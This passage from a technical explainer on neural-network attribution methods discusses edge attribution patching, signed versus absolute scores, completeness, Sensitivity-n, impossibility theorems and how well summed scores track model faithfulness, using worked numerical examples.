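Researchers face the same choice when they search a language model for a circuit. Edge attribution patching applies the patching estimates described earlier to the connections (edges) between the model's components (nodes). Researchers then keep the edges with the highest scores as a candidate circuit.

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) ranks edges by absolute score. The alternative is to rank by signed score, so that the edges that most support the answer come first. (If the scores measure a change in the loss instead of the logit, the signs have the opposite meaning.) The example network shows what can go wrong with the signed ranking. With zero as the replacement value, its four input edges have these scores at (2, 1):

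- x1 to h1: 8
- x2 to h1: −2
- x1 to h2: −2
- x2 to h2: −1

| Edges kept | Output |
|---|---|
| All four | 3 |
| Positive scores only | 8 |
| Three highest signed scores | 5 |
| Three largest absolute scores | 4 |

The edges with negative scores are part of the computation that produces the 3. Without them, the circuit gives a higher output than the full network, which can look like success if the only test is whether the circuit ranks the correct answer above the alternatives. Real models such as GPT-2 Small also contain such parts. Its attention heads called negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name in a sentence-completion task.

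Ranking edges by absolute value keeps those with large negative scores but hides which edges work against each other. If two edges score 50 and −50 and a third scores 3, the pair ranks first. Removing both would leave the estimated output unchanged, but removing only one would change it by 50, so a pruning program has to keep both or drop both. It also matters whether scores are averaged before or after taking absolute values. An edge that scores 4 on half the prompts and −4 on the other half has an average score of 0 but an average absolute score of 4. One compromise reserves a fixed share of places for the edges with the highest positive scores and fills the rest by absolute value.

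Ranking edges individually doesn't fully solve the problem, because the effect of removing one edge depends on which others are present. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) makes this objection to edge attribution patching. In the example, the edge from x1 to h1 has a score of 8, but removing it switches h1 off and lowers the output by only 6. Removing the edge from x2 to h1 then has no effect, even though its score is −2.

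*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* therefore treats the choice of edges as an optimisation problem. The hybrid framework first uses absolute scores to discard unpromising edges, then trains a mask over the rest to keep the circuit's output close to the full model's. The first step has to be generous in what it keeps, because some components, such as the S-inhibition heads in the framework's example, have low scores even though other components depend on them.

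*Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) draws similar graphs for single prompts. It replaces the model's multi-layer perceptrons, the layers between the attention layers, with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. It also fixes the attention weights and the LayerNorm denominators at their values for the prompt, as Ali and colleagues do for relevance. The connections between the graph's features are then linear, so the signed contributions to a feature add up to its weighted sum, apart from biases and the error of the replacement.

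The full graph is too large to read, so practitioners have to decide which nodes matter. One way is to divide the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges entering the same node. Edges of 6 and −3 then become shares of 2/3 and 1/3. The shares are never negative and sum to 1, so a program can multiply them along paths without the total growing. But if the edges are 100, −100 and 3, the two that cancel get 98.5% of the influence, and the edge of 3, which accounts for the node's entire value, gets 1.5%. The shares can help decide which nodes to keep, but the finished graph should show the signed weights.

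### A short procedure

The order in which a study makes and reports these choices matters, because most treatments of signs can't be undone.

1. **State the output and the baseline.** Both can change the sign of a score. According to Sarpong and Commey, earlier work found that switching Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline to the average input can reverse the sign of most features' scores.
2. **Report P, N and the gap from the expected total.** This has to happen before anyone clips, rescales or drops scores. In the example with the bias of −1, ten steps of Integrated Gradients give (3.6, −2.4). P is 3.6, N is 2.4, and their difference of 1.2 is 0.2 more than the expected total of 1.
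3. **Choose the treatment of signs from the question, and name it.**

| Question | Treatment |
|---|---|
| What raised this output, and what lowered it? | signed scores, two colours on one scale |
| What should we add first to raise the output? | highest signed score first |
| What can we remove with little effect? | smallest absolute score first, then check the output |
| Where is the evidence for this class? | positive scores, with N stated beside the map |
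| How much did this word contribute? | sum over its components |
| Which components reproduce the model's behaviour? | absolute scores to narrow the search, then a test of the whole circuit |

Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist, published in July 2026, covers part of this. They offer its ten items as a proposal, not an agreed standard. The first item is the explained output, the second is whether scores are "signed, absolute-valued, normalized, clipped, smoothed, thresholded, aggregated, or recolored" before display, and the third is the baseline. Other items include the approximation error, the results of sanity checks, and measures of faithfulness and stability.

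The checklist's ten items don't include reporting P and N. The item on approximation covers gaps caused by too few integration steps, but not gaps caused by biases or by a rule that loses relevance. The treatment of signs is also easy to overlook. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with a credit-risk model and an image classifier, and their entries for the second item list only the features, which are 14 data columns for the credit-risk model and pixels for the image classifier. A reader of the image example can't tell whether the map shows a score of −3 as −3, 0 or 3.

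## Does adding up make the scores faithful to the model?

Scores are faithful to a model if they predict what the model does when its inputs change. Completeness doesn't ensure this, because one can make almost any scores add up to the output. Suppose a random number generator gives x1 and x2 in the example network scores of 0.2 and 0.3. Multiplying both by 6 gives (1.2, 1.8), which sum to the output of 3. These scores are complete, but they contain no information about how the network uses each input, and x2 gets the larger score although it lowers the output. Rescaling works for any scores with a nonzero sum. If they sum to 0, one can add the missing amount in equal parts instead.

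Some published methods also close the gap by construction. *GRAIL* (2026), which scores regions of a time series with Shapley values, adds an extra player that receives whatever is missing from the total, so the average gap is 0.000 on all six groups of data in its tests. Its faithfulness, measured as the rank correlation between a region's score and the model's response to replacing that region, ranged from 0.657 to 0.921 across the same groups. The gap was the same in every group, so it can't explain these differences.

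Sarpong and Commey list the size of the gap as one existing measure of faithfulness, but they note that complete methods pass this test trivially.

### What a wrong total reveals

A wrong total is more informative than a right one. If nobody has adjusted the scores afterwards, a wrong total means that the method has missed something or counted it twice. In the earlier saturation example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the total at x = 2 is off by 1 because gradient times input misses the contribution of x.

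Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule loses completeness when a network multiplies neurons together. For ReLU(x1 − 1)·ReLU(x2) at (2, 1), with a zero baseline, the rule double counts by giving each input a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2 while the output is 1. The gates in LSTMs, an older type of network for text, multiply neurons in this way, and Ancona and colleagues advise against using the rule on such networks.

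A correct total also gives the scores a unit, which a ranking lacks.

For IG, the gap comes only from the numerical integration, so a small gap shows that the scores were computed accurately, not that IG answers the user's question. Gaps are also hard to compare between methods, because two methods can both have a gap of 0 and still give scores that add up to different totals. For example, *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) measures the gap of its method, Reveal-IG, against the start and end of Reveal-IG's own path. For images, that path ends at the average output over noisy copies of the image, whereas IG's path ends at the output for the image itself.

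### Testing smaller groups of features

Completeness concerns only what happens when all the features are removed together. Ancona and colleagues extend the requirement to smaller groups with a property they call Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every group of n features,

sum of the group's scores = f(x) − f(x with the group set to 0)

If n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero baseline. If n is 1, each score must equal the effect of removing that feature alone. We can check both cases on the example network at (2, 1).

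| Removed | New output | Required sum | IG | Shapley | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | −1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| x2 | 6 | −3 | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| Both | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

No pair of scores can satisfy all three rows, because the first two require scores of 4 and −3, which sum to 1 rather than the total the third row requires. The features interact, so removing x1 lowers the output by 4 if x2 is present and by 6 if it is absent, and a single score can't equal both. With ten features, ten scores would have to match the effects of removing 1,023 different groups of features.

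Ancona and colleagues state that the methods they study satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. For some of these methods, this condition is too strict. The function x1² + x2 is not linear, but IG and occlusion both score x1 as x1² and x2 as x2, and these scores are correct for every group of features. A set of scores can be correct for every group unless the features interact.

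Since no method can pass for every n in most networks, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one comes. For each input, they removed 100 random groups of features of each size and correlated the groups' total scores with the changes in output. They averaged the results over about a thousand inputs per dataset, using networks for digits, photographs and film reviews.

Occlusion did best for the smallest groups, and its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. Ancona and colleagues recommend IG, DeepLIFT or LRP for capturing the joint effects of many features. In one digit image, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest had more effect at first, but following IG's ranking had more effect after about 20 removals. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether removing pixels would raise or lower the output, even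 IG, whose scores are complete. All methods agreed and did almost perfectly on a very shallow network for film reviews, in which each word contributed nearly independently of the others.

These correlations do not test whether the scores add up to the output, because doubling every score, or adding the same number to each, leaves the correlation for groups of a fixed size unchanged. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) proves this for a similar measure, μFidelity, applied to the last layer of a network, where any scores of the form a·(true contribution) + b, with a positive a, reach the maximum of 1.

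### Different models with the same scores

Users often want to know what would happen if a feature changed slightly, for example whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's chances. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that complete and linear methods can't guarantee a better answer than guessing. The theorem, which appeared in a journal in 2024, uses the following definitions:

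- A method is complete if the scores sum to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline distribution, which may be a single point.
- A method is linear if, in a model that adds up separate functions of the features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. (The linearity axiom discussed earlier concerns sums of any two models.)

IG and SHAP satisfy both. Together, the two properties determine the scores in any model that adds up separate functions, one for each feature. A feature's score is its function's value at the input minus the function's average value over the baseline, so it doesn't depend on the slope at the input. The following functions of one feature show this with a baseline of 0.

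| Function | Output at 0, 1 and 2 | Slope at 2 | Score at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) | 0, 2, 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) | 0, 3, 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4·ReLU(x) − 5·ReLU(x − 1) | 0, 4, 3 | −1 | 3 |
| ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) | 0, 1, 0 | −1 | 0 |

When the score is 3, the output can be rising, flat or falling as x increases, and a score of 0 doesn't mean that the output is flat. Two functions can also have the same outputs around the input but different scores. From x = 1 onwards, x + 1 has the same outputs as the first function, but its score at 2 is 2 rather than 3 because its output at the baseline is 1.

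The proof generalises this construction. We choose any behaviour near the input, then change the function further away until the baseline average produces whatever score we want. This requires part of the baseline distribution to lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the class of models to contain the modified functions. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition because they can represent any piecewise-linear function.

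A rising model and a falling model can therefore have identical scores, and a rule that uses only those scores can't distinguish them. Bilodeau and colleagues express this using a rule's worst-case chance of being right about each kind of model. For rules based on complete and linear scores, the two chances add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin flip that is right half the time for each kind.

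The gradient gives the correct slopes of 1, 0 and −1 for the first three functions, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it is reliable for small enough changes. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that a complete method can't also give a score of 0 to every feature that has no effect close to the input. In the second function, for example, x has no effect near 2, but completeness requires a score of 3.

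### How much the theorem says about trained networks

The theorem formalises the difference between contributions and rates of change, so a defender of IG can reply that its scores were never meant to predict the effects of small input changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues respond that people use them this way. They quote a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on survival. That inference can be wrong even about the effect of removing a feature altogether. For example, the function x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 at (1, 1) has Shapley values of 0 for both features with a zero baseline, but removing either feature raises the output from 0 to 1.

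A more serious reply is that the theorem covers the worst case over all models, while training produces only some of them. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that the structure of the data or the learning algorithm might help in practice. Their one theoretical result about averages uses the models a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. They find that the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of cases. They require xⁿ to average between 1/2 and 1 over the baseline distribution, but this condition is not sufficient for the result. With n = 2 and a single baseline at 0.8, the signs differ in only about 2% of cases. The result holds if the baseline distribution also has a mean of 0, and the share is then about 30% for n = 2.

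They also tested trained networks on five sets of tabular data and three sets of images. For each set, they trained ten networks and took 20 test examples. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and checked how well each method's scores predicted whether raising the feature increased the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and IG were close to guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images, so the poor image results aren't specific to complete methods.

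The tests took a high score to mean that raising the feature increases the output, which may explain part of the failure on the first question. The sign of a contribution also depends on whether the feature is above or below its baseline. On the tabular data, the zero baseline was each feature's average, so many values were below it. IG generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, which fits this explanation. Dividing the score by the feature's difference from the baseline would give the right sign in a linear model. It would not help with the first three functions in the table, where the result is always 1.5.

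Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. For the functions in the table, outputs at 1.9 and 2.1 are enough to show whether the output rises or falls. One can test whether a model ignores a feature by trying random nearby values and checking whether the output ever changes. If there is a limit on how steep the model can be, enough trials make a missed effect unlikely. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. They estimate that detecting a 1% change in output from 5% changes in ten features, with a success rate above 90%, takes roughly 20,000 runs.

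SHAP can still do well on other tests. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) masked positions in 30 sales series in the order of their SHAP scores. The forecasts deteriorated much faster than with a random order, and they recovered much faster when the positions were restored in SHAP order. The advantage varied widely between series, and for masking its standard deviation was about as large as its average. These results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns changes near the input's actual value, because SHAP computes its scores from an operation close to masking.

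*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) presents a separate impossibility result, in which a "complete" ranking is one that orders all features without ties. It shows that when features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders, so no single ranking can agree with every model and also stay the same after retraining. The argument doesn't depend on whether the scores sum to the output. Caraker and colleagues also describe Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is incorrect, since IG has both.

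### When the scores add up to another model's output

Scores can also be complete for a model that differs from the one the user wants to explain. This can happen with concept-based explanations, which replace pixels with a small number of features found inside the network, such as textures or object parts. An encoder converts the network's internal values into concept values, and a decoder approximately reconstructs the internal values from them. The rest of the network computes an output from the reconstruction, and the method divides that output, rather than the original output, among the concepts.

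In the example network, the hidden values for the input (2, 1) are (3, 3). Suppose the only concept is the value of h1, and the decoder reconstructs the hidden layer as (3, 0). The reconstructed output is 2·3 − 0 = 6, and the concept gets a score of 6. The score equals the reconstructed output, but the original output is 3.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, separate the two errors:

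error of the summed scores ≤ fidelity error + additivity error

The fidelity error is the difference between the original and reconstructed outputs. The additivity error is the difference between the reconstructed output and the sum of the scores plus a baseline. Both errors are root mean squares over many inputs.

They measured both errors on a ResNet-50 with 5, 25 or 50 concepts, using 12,500 ImageNet photographs per set-up for each of three random seeds. For the four methods whose decoders only multiply by weights and add constants, the additivity error was below 0.00002, but the fidelity error was about 6 logits. If only one class's logit changed by 6, its odds would change by a factor of about 400. The scores added up almost exactly to the reconstructed model's output, but that output often differed substantially from the original model's.

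Better final layers would not have helped much. When Kůr and colleagues trained new ones on the concept values, the error fell by at most about 9%, which suggests that the concept values did not contain most of the missing information.

With a nonlinear decoder, the total of the occlusion scores was sometimes closer to the original output than the reconstructed output was, because the additivity and fidelity errors happened to partly cancel. One can make the scores add up to the original output exactly by counting everything the concepts miss as a further concept. In the example, this remainder would be h2, with a score of −3. But the remainder has no clear meaning, so the user learns only how much the named concepts fail to explain.

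### Do completeness and faithfulness move together?

The few direct comparisons suggest that adding up is at most weakly related to faithfulness. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied IG to OLMoE, a language model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The choice of experts can change abruptly along IG's path, which leaves a large gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output. Holding the choice fixed reduced the gap substantially. The size of the gap had a weak rank correlation with the results of faithfulness tests, −0.26 for deleting tokens and −0.22 for inserting them. Despite the gaps, ranking tokens by their scores beat a random order for 91% of the explained tokens in the deletion test and 78% in the insertion test.

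Nguyen also found that 29% of the attribution went to words the model had generated and 25% to the user's question. These shares can be correct for predicting the next word, but they don't mean that the question had little influence on the answer, because it also influenced the generated words. Readers could misinterpret even a complete set of scores in this way.

In *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather and climate models, IG's scores had largely settled after four integration steps, but the gap still varied considerably from case to case. *Causal Integrated Gradients* reports a median gap about 20 times that of ordinary IG on a dataset with 6,941 features. It argues that the gap is unlikely to affect its results because its tests use only the features' ranking. This is plausible for a small gap, but a numerical error can change the ranking if it falls mainly on a few features.

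Comparisons between methods also suggest that completeness doesn't ensure faithfulness. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) covered parts of photographs with blurred patches in the order of their scores. Guided backpropagation, which doesn't guarantee completeness, did substantially better than IG, which does. In the transformer tests by Ali and colleagues, correcting the totals for handwritten digits hardly changed the rankings.

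None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the total, because methods with different totals also divide them differently among the inputs. Tests that compare the sizes of scores can isolate it, but tests that use only their rankings can't. In the example network, the scores (6, −3) and (12, −6) rank the inputs identically, but removing x2 raises the output by 3, which matches only the first pair.
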